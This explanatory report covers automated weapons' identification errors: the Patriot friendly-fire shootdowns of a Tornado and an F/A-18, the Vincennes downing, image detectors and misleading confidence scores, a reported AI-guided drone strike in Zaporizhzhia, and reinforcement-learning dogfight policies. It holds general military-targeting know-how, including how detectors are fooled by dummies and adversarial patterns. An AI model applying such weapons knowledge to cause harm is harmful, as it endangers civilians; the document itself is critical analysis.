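The Patriot identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were based on the many types available worldwide, and the RAF board found them "very broad". The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent towards the airfield. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

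Both the battery and the Tornado had IFF problems. Coalition aircraft used an unencrypted code called Mode 1, and the Tornado also carried the encrypted Mode 4. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's Mode 4 before engine start, yet the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. It considered a power-supply failure the most likely reason. Some failures of this kind gave no warning in the cockpit, so the airmen had no reason to follow the procedure for flying without IFF. The board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement, and that the missing Mode 1 codes made the accident more probable. The codes may have mattered less than the board's conclusion implies, since a power failure could have disabled both modes.

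The battery also had no data link to its headquarters. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board described the battery as operating "autonomously", by which it meant cut off from the wider command, not without a crew. It judged that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. In a Massachusetts Institute of Technology thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) points out that the missing link left the battery dependent on one source of identification, Mode 4, which failed.

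The board also criticised the crew's training, which had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not focused on recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, like the jet in the invented example. It is uncertain how long they could have waited. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had less than 10 seconds to decide, while the board says they had a minute, though the two figures may be measured from different moments.

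US Central Command's own investigation attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed transponder and found that the crew had followed existing procedures (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The British account is more complete, because the failed transponder explains why the Tornado sent no identification signal but not why the software classified a descending jet without one as a missile.

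### The US Navy F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders left the Patriots in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, a precaution that failed on 2 April. Hawley explains that the commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target before the system could fire.

Two US Navy F/A-18s were flying south after bombing Baghdad. According to CNA (2018), a US military research organisation, an early-warning aircraft had reported them as friendly, but the Patriot system listed them as unknown and did not connect its tracks with that report. It then classified the leading jet as a ballistic missile that would land in the area it was defending. The officer in charge at the battalion's command post ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. Hawley says the officer only wanted to prepare for an engagement, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries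 were in automatic mode. With a launcher ready, the system fired within seconds and killed one of the pilots, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Accounts of the cause differ. According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference produced a false track where there was no missile. The interceptor flew towards it, switched on its own seeker and found the F/A-18. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's summary, which states that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. According to the summary, two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, and each one's report made the others more confident. If the same interference affected both batteries, their agreement was not independent confirmation.

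### One error in a million

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined the Patriot's performance throughout the war. The full report is classified, but the public summary calls the defence against ballistic missiles a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success.

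The Defense Science Board's findings on friendly fire were broader than the RAF board's. The RAF board had found a fault in one aircraft's transponder, whereas the Defense Science Board concluded that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in general, as it had in many training exercises. It also found that air-defence systems did not share and match their tracks, and that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than the war that took place. Its public summary does not mention the RAF board's main complaint about the software, which was that the anti-radiation-missile criteria were too broad.

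The American committee also drew attention to the number of opportunities for error. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in an area with some 60 Patriot fire units, so the units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If every flight passed every unit once, there would be 41,000 × 60 = 2,460,000 observations. This is a rough guide, because most flights came near only some of the units, and a unit can classify the same aircraft repeatedly.

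Suppose the software mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile once in a million observations. The expected number of such mistakes over the 30 days of the campaign is then 2.46. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−2.46), or about 91 per cent. Yet a system with this error rate would almost certainly pass any ordinary trial.

The same numbers can be used to estimate how much a crew should trust the label. If the software also recognises all nine real missiles, it will produce 11.46 missile labels on average, and 21 per cent of them will be false. With one error in 100,000 observations, it would produce 24.6 false missile labels, nearly three for each real missile. According to Hawley, two of the 11 actual engagements by US units, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. This is close to 21 per cent partly by luck, because the number of observations and the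 error rate are both assumptions.

The problem arises from the ratio of friendly to hostile objects, which the Defense Science Board put at 4,000 to 1. The ratio compares flights with missile engagements over the whole campaign (41,000 to nine, or about 4,600 to 1), not objects in the sky at one moment. Had Iraq fired 900 missiles, the same software would have had the same error rate, but only 0.3 per cent of its missile labels would have been false. The ratio also makes a missing IFF reply weaker evidence that an object is hostile. If 1 per cent of the flights had a silent transponder, there were 410 silent friendly flights, compared with nine missiles.

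Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A transponder that fails usually stays broken, so an aircraft that meets one battery's criteria for a missile may also meet the next battery's. Several false alarms can therefore occur within an hour after weeks without one.

### Crews trained to trust the software

A crew that checked every label could catch some of these errors. In 2004 the general in charge of the US Army's air-defence centre asked Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, and colleagues to find out why the Patriot crews had not caught them. They found that a series of tests before the war had already shown the Patriot misclassifying tracks. Developers had not fully fixed the problem, and the crews' training and procedures did not cover it. Developers had assumed that operators would compensate for the software's errors, but nobody had tested this.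 In training, crews mostly drilled fixed routines, and their units taught them to trust the system without question.

Hawley traces the Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where it was reasonable to let a computer fight the battle. The Patriot works in lower and more crowded airspace, where misidentification is much more likely, but its automatic mode gives operators few chances to influence an engagement. Hawley calls its algorithms "brittle", meaning that they cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Operators must therefore recognise these situations themselves, after hours of inactivity. If their training has not prepared them for this, Hawley argues, the result is a "de facto fully automated system". In the Tornado case the crew launched the missile, so the engagement was not autonomous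 by the definition used for autonomous weapons, but their approval added little to the software's classification.

More human involvement may not solve the problem by itself. CNA found that mistaken identity, often the result of human judgment, accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. In the F/A-18 case, the operator gave the order without examining the track. CNA therefore recommends safeguards that take effect earlier, such as set corridors for returning aircraft and routine comparison of tracks between systems. These measures reduce the number of doubtful cases that reach a crew with a minute or less to decide.

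The Army has since changed its procedures. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a manual under which Patriot crews may engage aircraft only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of friendly fire. Crews typically use automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles. The manual-mode rule protects an aircraft only if the software has classified it as an aircraft. The Patriot had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 a ballistic missile, so it could still have engaged both automatically under the new rule.

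### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, mistakenly shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) includes a review by Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wrote that the ship's Aegis system had performed as designed and that its sensor data were accurate.

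The airliner was climbing and above 13,000 feet when the ship fired. But in the last 20 to 30 seconds before the captain's decision, a crew member reported that it was losing height, and three others believed this too. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, the crew also misinterpreted the data on the airliner's speed and bearing. The first official statements contained similar errors. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe at first described an aircraft diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its usual air corridor. The inquiry found that it had been slower, climbing and inside the corridor.

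The crew had also identified the airliner as an F-14 fighter. An operator had received an IFF reply in a mode that Iranian F-14s used, although the airliner was not transmitting in that mode. The equipment accepted replies only from a set range, which the operator had placed over the airport where the flight began. The range stayed there unless someone moved it by hand, so the reply may have come from another aircraft. Aegis did not determine the type of aircraft because its designers had left that judgment to people.

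Crowe doubted that these mistakes decided the outcome. Even without them, the captain would have had less than five minutes to respond to an unidentified aircraft that was heading for the ship and ignoring its warnings. Crowe nevertheless recommended improving the displays, including by showing whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. The inquiry therefore did not rule out the system as a contributor, since a system can hold accurate data and still display them in a way that people misread under pressure.

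Telling the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado to trust the system would have made that accident more likely, because they needed to be more sceptical of their screen. Telling the Vincennes crew to distrust theirs would not have helped, because they needed to read it more carefully.

### Whether readable rules make outcomes foreseeable

Wood and Rebera call rule-based systems "generally transparent" to define their subject, and do not defend the claim at length. The Tornado inquiry partly supports it, because the RAF board could name the criteria that the aircraft had met and say how those criteria should change. An investigator examining a large neural network would find no written criterion to tighten.

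Reading a rule shows only which label follows from a given set of measurements. To foresee the loss of the Tornado, someone would have had to combine the Patriot's criteria with several facts that were not in its program. A transponder could fail without warning the crew, and the approach to Ali Al Salem brought aircraft down towards a battery that had neither the Mode 1 codes nor a data link. Different people were in a position to know these facts. According to the Ministry of Defence, the people who wrote the approach procedures had not considered the positions of the Patriot batteries.

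Wood and Rebera apply the idea of opacity in practice to models too large for anyone to examine, but it also fits the Patriot, whose rules are easy to read. Its engineers could inspect the criteria, but its crews had not learned where the criteria were unreliable, and the Tornado's crew did not know that their flight profile matched a missile's. Experts could foresee the general danger, and Hawley had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992. He claims that specialists are very good at predicting what kinds of error such systems will produce, but very bad at predicting how many will occur or when.

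Readable rules may also not be enough to explain an accident. The Defense Science Board noted that investigators of the friendly-fire incidents often had too little data to establish the exact causes. If Hawley is right about the interference in the F/A-18 case, the system may have followed every rule as written while responding to a missile that did not exist.

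## Target recognition learned from images

A weapon can tell a ballistic missile from an aircraft by speed and altitude, but it needs a camera to tell a parked tank from a parked tractor. Programmers have never found a practical way to describe, pixel by pixel, what a tank looks like from every side. Older weapons avoid this problem by comparing the camera's view with a stored picture of a place. Newer ones use a neural network trained on labelled images and can find objects whose position nobody knew beforehand.

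### Matching a camera image to a stored scene

The American Tomahawk cruise missile has used a scene-matching system, the Digital Scene Matching Area Correlator (DSMAC), since the 1980s. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, explains that the missile's computer compares images of the ground with stored references tied to coordinates. In the textbook version, planners reduce an aerial photograph to a grid of light and dark cells. The missile's camera produces a smaller grid in flight, and the computer slides it across the stored one, counting the matching cells at each position. The position with the most matches shows where the missile is, so it can correct its course. Scene matching does not by itself make a missile an autonomous weapon, because a person has already chosen the target.

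Suppose the camera's grid has 100 cells and the computer tries 10,000 positions. At a wrong position, about 50 cells agree by chance. At the right one, perhaps 90 agree, a score that a wrong position would practically never reach by chance. If fresh snow hides half the ground, the hidden cells agree only by chance, so the right position scores about 45 + 25 = 70. Any single wrong position has about a 1 in 25,000 chance of reaching 70, but there is roughly a one-in-three chance that at least one of the 10,000 does. Matching real ground is harder still, because fields and rows of houses repeat.

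The count can also show that the missile is over ground that is not in its memory, because the best of the 10,000 positions will then usually score only in the high 60s. A designer can therefore require a score of at least 80 and have the missile rely on its other navigation when no position reaches it. In the snow example, the computer would reject the match, which is a safe way to fail.

Scene matching needs little computing power. According to Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, the Russian Kh-101 cruise missile does it with an Intel 386 processor in a unit weighing about 20 kilograms, and a computer the size of a credit card is now enough. But the method works only where planners already have a picture, and it cannot find a vehicle that arrived after the picture was taken. To find such vehicles, weapon makers use trained detectors, which run on somewhat more powerful modules.

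### Training a detector

A detector is a neural network that finds objects in an image and assigns each one to a class. To build one, people draw a box around every relevant object in a large set of images and label it. For each new image the network produces many candidate boxes, each with a raw score s for every class. A formula called softmax then turns the raw scores into shares that add up to 1:

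pᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)

Suppose the classes are tank, truck and car, and the raw scores for one box are 4, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. The tank's share is 54.6 / 58.3, or about 94 per cent. The truck gets 4.7 per cent and the car 1.7 per cent.

Training compares these shares with the label. A common loss is L = −ln(p), where p is the share of the correct class. If the object is a tank, the loss is 0.07, and if it is a car, the loss is 4.07. The slope of this loss with respect to each raw score is the class's share minus 1 for the correct class, and just the share for the others. For the misclassified car the slopes are 0.94, 0.05 and −0.98, so the optimiser changes the weights to lower the tank score and raise the car score. Another part of the loss measures how far the network's box lies from the one a person drew.

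This procedure lets the network use any feature that lowers the loss on the training images, including mud, shadows or the time of year. It does not require the network to use a tank's turret or gun.

In use, the software merges overlapping boxes and discards those that score below a threshold that a person sets. Pixel Magazine's *Start-up da NATO leva IA autónoma a drones de reconhecimento e ataque* (2026) describes a demonstration by the Swedish company Scaleout Systems in which the screen shows a military vehicle's designation and an identification probability of 89 per cent before an automatic strike. That strike would go ahead with a threshold of 85 per cent but not 90.

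Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but causes the system to miss more real targets. Suppose that in a test with 100 tanks and 100 tractors, a threshold of 50 per cent accepts 95 tanks and 20 tractors, while one of 90 per cent accepts 70 tanks and 4 tractors. In farmland with 100 tractors for every tank, even the stricter setting would accept nearly six tractors for every tank it accepted, because a low error rate still produces many errors when tractors are so common. False missile labels can outnumber true ones for the same reason.

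### Why a high score does not mean a familiar object

This detector has no class for combine harvesters, so when it processes a picture of one, the formula still divides a total of 1 among tank, truck and car. If the harvester's unloading pipe affects the network much as a gun barrel does, the raw scores may again be 4, 1 and 0. The screen will then show "tank, 94 per cent", which means only that "tank" fits better than "truck" or "car".

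Softmax can even hide evidence that an image matches none of the classes well. It depends only on the differences between raw scores, so −6, −9 and −10 produce the same 94 per cent for the top class as 4, 1 and 0. An engineer who saw the raw scores might notice the poor match, but the percentage does not show it. Larger differences also inflate the percentage. Scores of 8, 2 and 0 give 99.7 per cent, so an odd object with a very long pipe could receive a higher figure than a real tank.

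Engineers have partial remedies. Many detectors include a "background" class, trained on parts of images that contain no labelled object. This works for backgrounds like those in the training set, but a harvester that appears in none of the images may not be classified as background. Recent detectors in the widely used YOLO family ("You Only Look Once") often score each class separately, converting a raw score s to 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), so every score can be low at once. However, training still fixes the scores only for the kinds of object it included. If the harvester received a raw score of 4 for one of the classes, the formula would convert it to 98 per cent.

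Another remedy is calibration, in which engineers adjust the scores until about 940 of every 1,000 boxes marked 94 per cent are correct. The percentage is then reliable for images similar to those used in the check. It may be wrong for images from a new country or a new camera, and the score does not show that the images have changed. DSMAC's count of matching cells is more informative because it drops when the view is unfamiliar.

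### When weather, terrain or sensors change

A toy detector with two features shows how a change of weather can cause an error. T measures how strongly an object's outline resembles a turret, and M measures how clearly the ground shows track marks, both from 0 to 1. All the tanks in the training images stood on mud, so the optimiser gave the marks the larger weight. The raw tank score is 2T + 3M, and the raw truck score is always 2.

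| Scene | T | M | Tank score | Share for "tank" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank on mud | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 88% |
| Same tank after fresh snow | 0.8 | 0 | 1.6 | 40% |
| Truck parked on old track marks | 0 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 60% |
| Plywood dummy with marks drawn behind it | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 88% |

The detector misses the tank in snow and mistakes both the truck and the dummy for tanks. Because it has only two weights, an engineer would see the problem at once and lower the weight of 3. In a detector with millions of weights, engineers usually discover such a dependence only when a test happens to include snow.

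Changes in terrain and sensor have the same effect. A tank whose engine has been running appears bright in an infrared image but may be nearly invisible after a night with the engine off. A replacement camera with a different lens or resolution changes almost every pixel, even if the scene looks the same to a person.

The obvious remedy is a wider range of images. Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* notes that a detector for enemy drones needs thousands of examples across different lighting, weather, angles and sensors. For example, five kinds of weather, four of lighting, eight viewing angles and three sensors make 480 combinations, so ten images of each would total 4,800 for one class. The combinations that matter most in war are often the hardest to collect because combat footage may be too sensitive to move or too difficult to transmit, as Defence Blog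 explains.

Scaleout and the French company AI Verse propose to fill the gap in training data with computer-generated images and federated learning, in which each site trains on its own footage and shares the weight changes instead of the images. Both methods address a real shortage, but they also create new unknowns. Generated images differ from real ones in ways their makers may not notice, which is a distribution shift. Once the weights have changed in the field, earlier test results are for a different version of the detector.

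Armies have long used paint, nets and dummy vehicles to fool people, and these can fool detectors too. Researchers have also computed patterns that look meaningless to a person but cause a detector to miss an object or misclassify it. A pattern designed against one network sometimes works against another, so keeping a network's weights secret gives only partial protection.

Some users may accept many errors. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN argue that even a 25 per cent error rate would hardly matter if the weapons were numerous enough. If errors are independent, four drones have a 1 − 0.25⁴ = 99.6 per cent chance of at least one success. However, drones of the same type usually have the same weights, so all four are likely to make the same mistake in the same scene. The argument also omits the harm from errors. If 100 such drones attack, about 25 go wrong and endanger the people near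 whatever they hit.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone crashed into a wall in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about 14 kilometres from the front, and exploded, killing three civilians. *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026) names them as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. Kramer (2026), in the New York Times investigation *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that an experimental AI system guided the drone, based on accounts from Ukrainian air-defence commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage.

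According to these sources, operators programmed the drone, a cheap fixed-wing model called the Molniya, to fly to a particular petrol station. Near the station, the drone's software selected the exact target, most likely propane tanks, which its developers had trained it to recognise. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get around an apartment building on the way to its target and exploded near a group of people sheltering there.

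The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. In the wreckage from this and other attacks on the city, investigators found no antennas but did find Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small commercial computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The software was not encrypted, and Ukrainian officials said they could see stored images of the terrain, which kept the drone on course, and code that showed which types of object it would attack. The Molniya therefore seems to have used stored images to find the petrol station and a trained detector to find the tanks.

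The list of target types is much better evidence that the software could select targets than the missing antenna or the Jetson. As DroneXL points out, the missing antenna does not settle the matter, because a drone can fly to preset coordinates without one. DroneXL adds that such a drone would have no use for a Jetson, but this does not quite follow, because it also reports that another Russian drone, the V2U, used the same module to navigate by matching camera images against stored terrain.

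The public cannot check that list. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) observes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in The New York Times's article. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters debris from two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules in those were Jetson Orins. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* states that modules from the fatal attack were also unencrypted, but the only account of what the software contained comes from officials on one side of the war.

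It is also unclear whether the software had already selected a propane tank when the drone hit the wall. If it had not, the immediate cause of the deaths was that the drone failed to avoid a building, which could also happen to a drone flying to preset coordinates. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the detector misidentified an object. If it had worked perfectly, it would have steered an explosive into a propane tank in a city. Local officials told Kramer that Russia had aimed its trial drones at petrol stations and military recruitment centres, but they did not know why Russia had chosen those targets.

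Claims that the strike was a "first" need careful wording. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, told Kramer that it would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with self-targeting AI. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) makes the broader claim that these were the first deaths Russia has inflicted "without a human in the loop", which cannot be right if landmines count. A week earlier, Small Wars Journal (2026) had described a Ukrainian test in which, according to drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, ten drones cut their communications link, searched for targets and struck them. Kyiv has not confirmed his account.

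People can also disagree about who selected the target, because the operators chose the petrol station and the software chose the propane tank. The definition by critical functions does not specify how finely to describe a target, but treating the tank as the target fits it better, because the operators did not know which object the drone would hit. The contrast is clearer with the AI guidance that *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes. In those tests, each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, detect a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence maintains that a person still makes the decision to strike.

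### What investigators can read in a trained detector

Readable code with a propane-tank classifier is better described as proof of what the hardware could do than as "proof of what the hardware was doing", as DroneXL calls it. A typical detector's software consists of a short program that people wrote and a large file of weights. The program contains the class names, the threshold and the instructions for what happens after a detection. An investigator can read these much as the RAF board read the Patriot's criteria. One line might make the drone dive at any box marked "propane tank" with a score above 60 per cent.

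The list of classes also shows what a detector cannot identify. If it has no class for people, no later rule can cancel an attack because people are standing beside a tank. An investigator could check this quickly by reading the list, without understanding the model's weights.

The weights determine what the network classifies as a propane tank, but they are not readable in this way. To find out whether a white water tank or a parked bus would also be classified as one, investigators would have to copy the software to a working module, give it pictures and note the scores. The lack of encryption makes such experiments possible, and they can be very informative. But a colour image of 640 by 640 pixels contains 1,228,800 numbers, so any set of test pictures covers a tiny part of what the camera might capture. Tools such as heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a score,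 help investigators choose better tests.

To explain a particular strike, investigators would also need the images the camera took in the last seconds. From those they could recompute which box scored highest and by how much, but they could not determine why.

The training images might explain more than the code. Vadym Kushnikov, of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that the drone was "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". If so, the virtual petrol stations would show which weather, angles and surroundings the developers had considered. The drone does not have to carry those images, since the finished detector runs without them. The developers may be unsure how their system behaves over a real city. According to DroneXL, Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defences, believes they are using the attacks to look for the system's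 mistakes.

### A Swedish test within a map drawn by people

In January 2026 a small drone flew over a snow-covered test range in Sweden and detected several objects. Its software ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, and the drone flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive on it. *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that people defined the mission, started the system and kept a pilot on standby with a working link throughout, but the pilot never intervened. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) adds that the drone relied on a map people had drawn.

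Most of the technical detail comes from the developer, Scaleout. It describes what appears to be the same test, at Karlskoga, where YOLO detectors ran on a Jetson Orin Nano at −18 °C. Scaleout identifies the aircraft as an Airolit S1, while InternetUA calls it the ALMA, a drone of the arms manufacturer BAE Systems. InternetUA also notes that BAE's press release about the three-day event does not mention the strike.

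The ranking step applies a written rule to the learned scores. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* says only that the onboard logic selects targets according to the mission's requirements and data about the surroundings. A simple hypothetical rule could multiply each object's score by a value that planners assign to its class. Suppose a missile launcher is worth 10 and a truck 3. A real truck with a score of 95 per cent gets 0.95 × 3 = 2.85. A harvester that the detector wrongly marks as a launcher, with a score of 55 per cent, gets 0.55 × 10 = 5.5, so the drone attacks the harvester. Anyone can read and approve this rule, but it can rank an uncertain detection of a valuable target above a nearly certain detection of an ordinary one.

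The Swedish and Russian drones used the same family of computer, and people set the destination or search area for both, but the harm a mistake could do depended on the surroundings. At Karlskoga, a mistaken label would have led to damage on a test range, and a pilot could have stopped the attack. At Zaporizhzhia, the operators had no radio link, and people were sheltering beside the drone's route. A boundary on a map limits where a detector's mistakes can do harm, but it does not make the labels inside it more accurate, and it is of little use if the drone crashes on the way.

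One successful strike also cannot establish how reliable the Swedish system is. A drone that picks the right vehicle only half the time has a 50% chance of passing a single trial. The snow may not have made the test harder, either. If the developers trained the detector mainly on winter scenes, a green summer field would be more difficult.

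## Combat manoeuvring trained in simulation

Developers of combat manoeuvring software often use reinforcement learning, in which an optimiser adjusts a policy according to how its simulated fights turn out. They use it because nobody can label the correct stick position at every instant of a dogfight (a close-range fight between aircraft) the way people can label a picture of a tank. Policies trained this way have flown a real fighter jet since December 2022, but air forces and manufacturers have published very little about how well they fought.

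### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning divides a fight into short time steps. The state is the whole simulated situation at one step, including the position, speed and heading of every aircraft. The policy receives an observation, which may leave out part of the state, and returns an action, such as settings for the throttle and tail surfaces. The simulator then calculates the next state and the reward for that step.

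The optimiser looks for the weights that maximise the expected discounted reward:

E[r₀ + γ × r₁ + γ² × r₂ + ...] = E[Σ γᵗ × rₜ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and E is the average over many fights, whose starting positions and hits vary by chance. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 10 counts as 10 now, about 6 after ten steps and about 0.06 after a hundred.

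*Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Szehr et al., 2025) uses this value in a two-dimensional simulator whose steps typically last a tenth of a second, so the weight of a reward halves with about every 1.4 seconds of delay. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio et al., 2025) moves to three dimensions, with γ = 0.995 and steps of a hundredth of a second, which gives almost the same halving time. The policies that steer the aircraft in these studies are therefore optimised mostly for the next few seconds.

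The three-dimensional study trained separate policies for three tasks: getting behind an enemy, shooting it down and getting away from it. The aircraft carried only cannon. The rewards were as follows:

| Event | Engage | Attack | Defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashing, leaving the map or being shot down | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Firing a shot | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Destroying the enemy | none | 1 to 10, highest from directly behind | none |
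| Good position, at each step | up to 0.05 | up to 0.05 | none |
| Change in distance to the enemy | none | none | positive if it grows, negative if it shrinks |

Small numbers in such a table can matter as much as large ones. An attacker that held a perfect position forever would collect 0.05 / (1 − 0.995) = 10 points after discounting, the same as for an immediate kill from directly behind. An attacker in a perfect position therefore gains nothing by firing sooner. Real positions are imperfect and can be lost, which makes an early shot worth more, but a reader of the table would be unlikely to notice how close the two rewards are.

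In the two-dimensional study, Selmonaj and colleagues gave their escape policy a small reward at each step for staying far from the enemy. The aircraft survived for less time than with penalties alone, because the policy could collect enough of these rewards to finish with a positive total even if the aircraft was shot down. When the reward also required high speed, the aircraft flew out of the permitted area more often.

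They also tested a stronger penalty for friendly fire, which applied to the aircraft that was hit as well as the one that fired. It reduced friendly fire but produced more draws, so they kept the weaker penalty and concluded that accepting some risk of friendly fire can improve combat performance. That choice is reasonable in a simulator, but in a real weapon the size of the penalty would influence how often the weapon hit its own side.

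### One training cycle

Selmonaj and colleagues trained their three-dimensional policies with a method called Simple Policy Optimization. One cycle works like this:

1. The current policy flies simulated fights for 6,000 steps, and the computer records every observation, action and reward.
2. A second network, the critic, estimates how much discounted reward the policy usually collects from each situation. The program compares this estimate with what followed the recorded action. If the critic predicted 2 and the fight yielded 3.5, the action has an advantage of +1.5.
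3. The optimiser changes the policy's weights so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage become less likely.
4. The optimiser also corrects the critic, and the next cycle begins with new fights flown by the changed policy.

Six thousand steps contain a good deal of luck, so the third step must not change the policy too much. For each recorded action, the optimiser tries to maximise

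ρ × A − |A| / (2ε) × (ρ − 1)²

where A is the advantage, ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and ε is 0.25. If A is positive, the expression is largest at ρ = 1 + ε = 1.25. If A is negative, it is largest at 0.75. Suppose the old policy turned hard left 20 per cent of the time in some situation. If the turn had a positive advantage, the cycle aims for 25 per cent, and if it had a negative one, for 15 per cent. Real controls move continuously instead of offering a few choices, but the formula works in the same way.

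Training takes thousands of such cycles. The researchers gradually reduced the size of the weight changes over the first 15 million steps, or 2,500 batches. On a 32-core processor, the first stage took about 10 hours for each policy and later stages took up to 30. The method never requires anyone to find out why the left turn worked. A positive advantage means only that more reward than usual followed the turn, which might be because of the turn itself, a later manoeuvre or an opponent's mistake.

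### Curricula and self-play

A policy with random weights will almost never hit a skilled opponent, so it earns hardly any of the rewards that training depends on. Designers therefore use a curriculum, a sequence of increasingly difficult opponents. In the two-dimensional study by Selmonaj and colleagues, opponents stay in one place at the first level and move at random at the second. At the third, they follow handwritten rules, which include turning towards the nearest aircraft and occasionally fleeing. The opponent at the fourth level is the policy trained at the third, and the opponent at the fifth is a mixture of earlier policies.

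In self-play, a policy trains against copies of itself, so its opponent improves at the same rate and training requires no recordings of human pilots. But the policy can cycle through strategies without improving overall, as in rock, paper, scissors, where a player who adapts to paper becomes vulnerable to rock. League play reduces this risk by drawing opponents from a pool of different policies.

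In the three-dimensional study, the F-16 attack policy trained through league play won 64 per cent of its fights against its predecessor from the self-play stage and lost 15 per cent. The policy for the A-4, a slower aircraft, won 56 per cent and lost 19 per cent. League play therefore helped, but these percentages do not measure how either policy would perform against a human pilot or a program trained elsewhere with different rewards.

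### What the finished network contains

Training produces a file of weights. The networks in the three-dimensional study are small by current standards, with layers of 200 units, but the connections between just two such layers require 200 × 200 = 40,000 weights. The finished policy has the form of a control law, like the one for the ship's gun, but the gun's law has a single gain, which an engineer chose and can defend.

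The policy outputs a command for the present step. Its weights contain no flight path for the next ten seconds, no list of manoeuvres considered and rejected, and no statement of purpose. Investigators can ask a human pilot after landing why he broke off an attack, and his answer gives them something to check, even though it may be wrong. The critic could score how well the fight was going at each moment, but it could not give a reason for a manoeuvre, and the aircraft does not need the critic to fly.

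### Readable rules with evolved numbers

ALPHA, a program that became known in 2016, had a design partway between handwritten rules and a neural network. The American company Psibernetix developed it with the US Air Force Research Laboratory to fly groups of simulated aircraft armed with missiles. Gene Lee, a retired Air Force colonel who had taught air combat, reported that he could not shoot down any of its aircraft in a simulator and that it shot him down in every long engagement.

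ALPHA used fuzzy rules, in which a condition can be partly true. For example, "close" might be fully true below 5 kilometres, completely false above 15, and fall evenly in between. An enemy at 8 kilometres is then "close" to a degree of (15 − 8) / 10 = 0.7. If "pointing at us" is true to a degree of 0.4, a rule that requires both conditions usually takes the smaller value, 0.4. The program blends the actions from all the rules, weighting each action by its rule's value, so its output changes gradually instead of switching abruptly at a threshold.

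The number of fuzzy rules grows exponentially with the number of measurements, as it does with other conditions. With ten measurements and three labels for each, such as "close", "medium" and "far", a complete table would need 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules. A fuzzy tree avoids this by combining the measurements two at a time and passing each result to the next table. It needs only nine tables of nine rules, or 81 rules in all, but it can no longer have a separate rule for every combination of labels.

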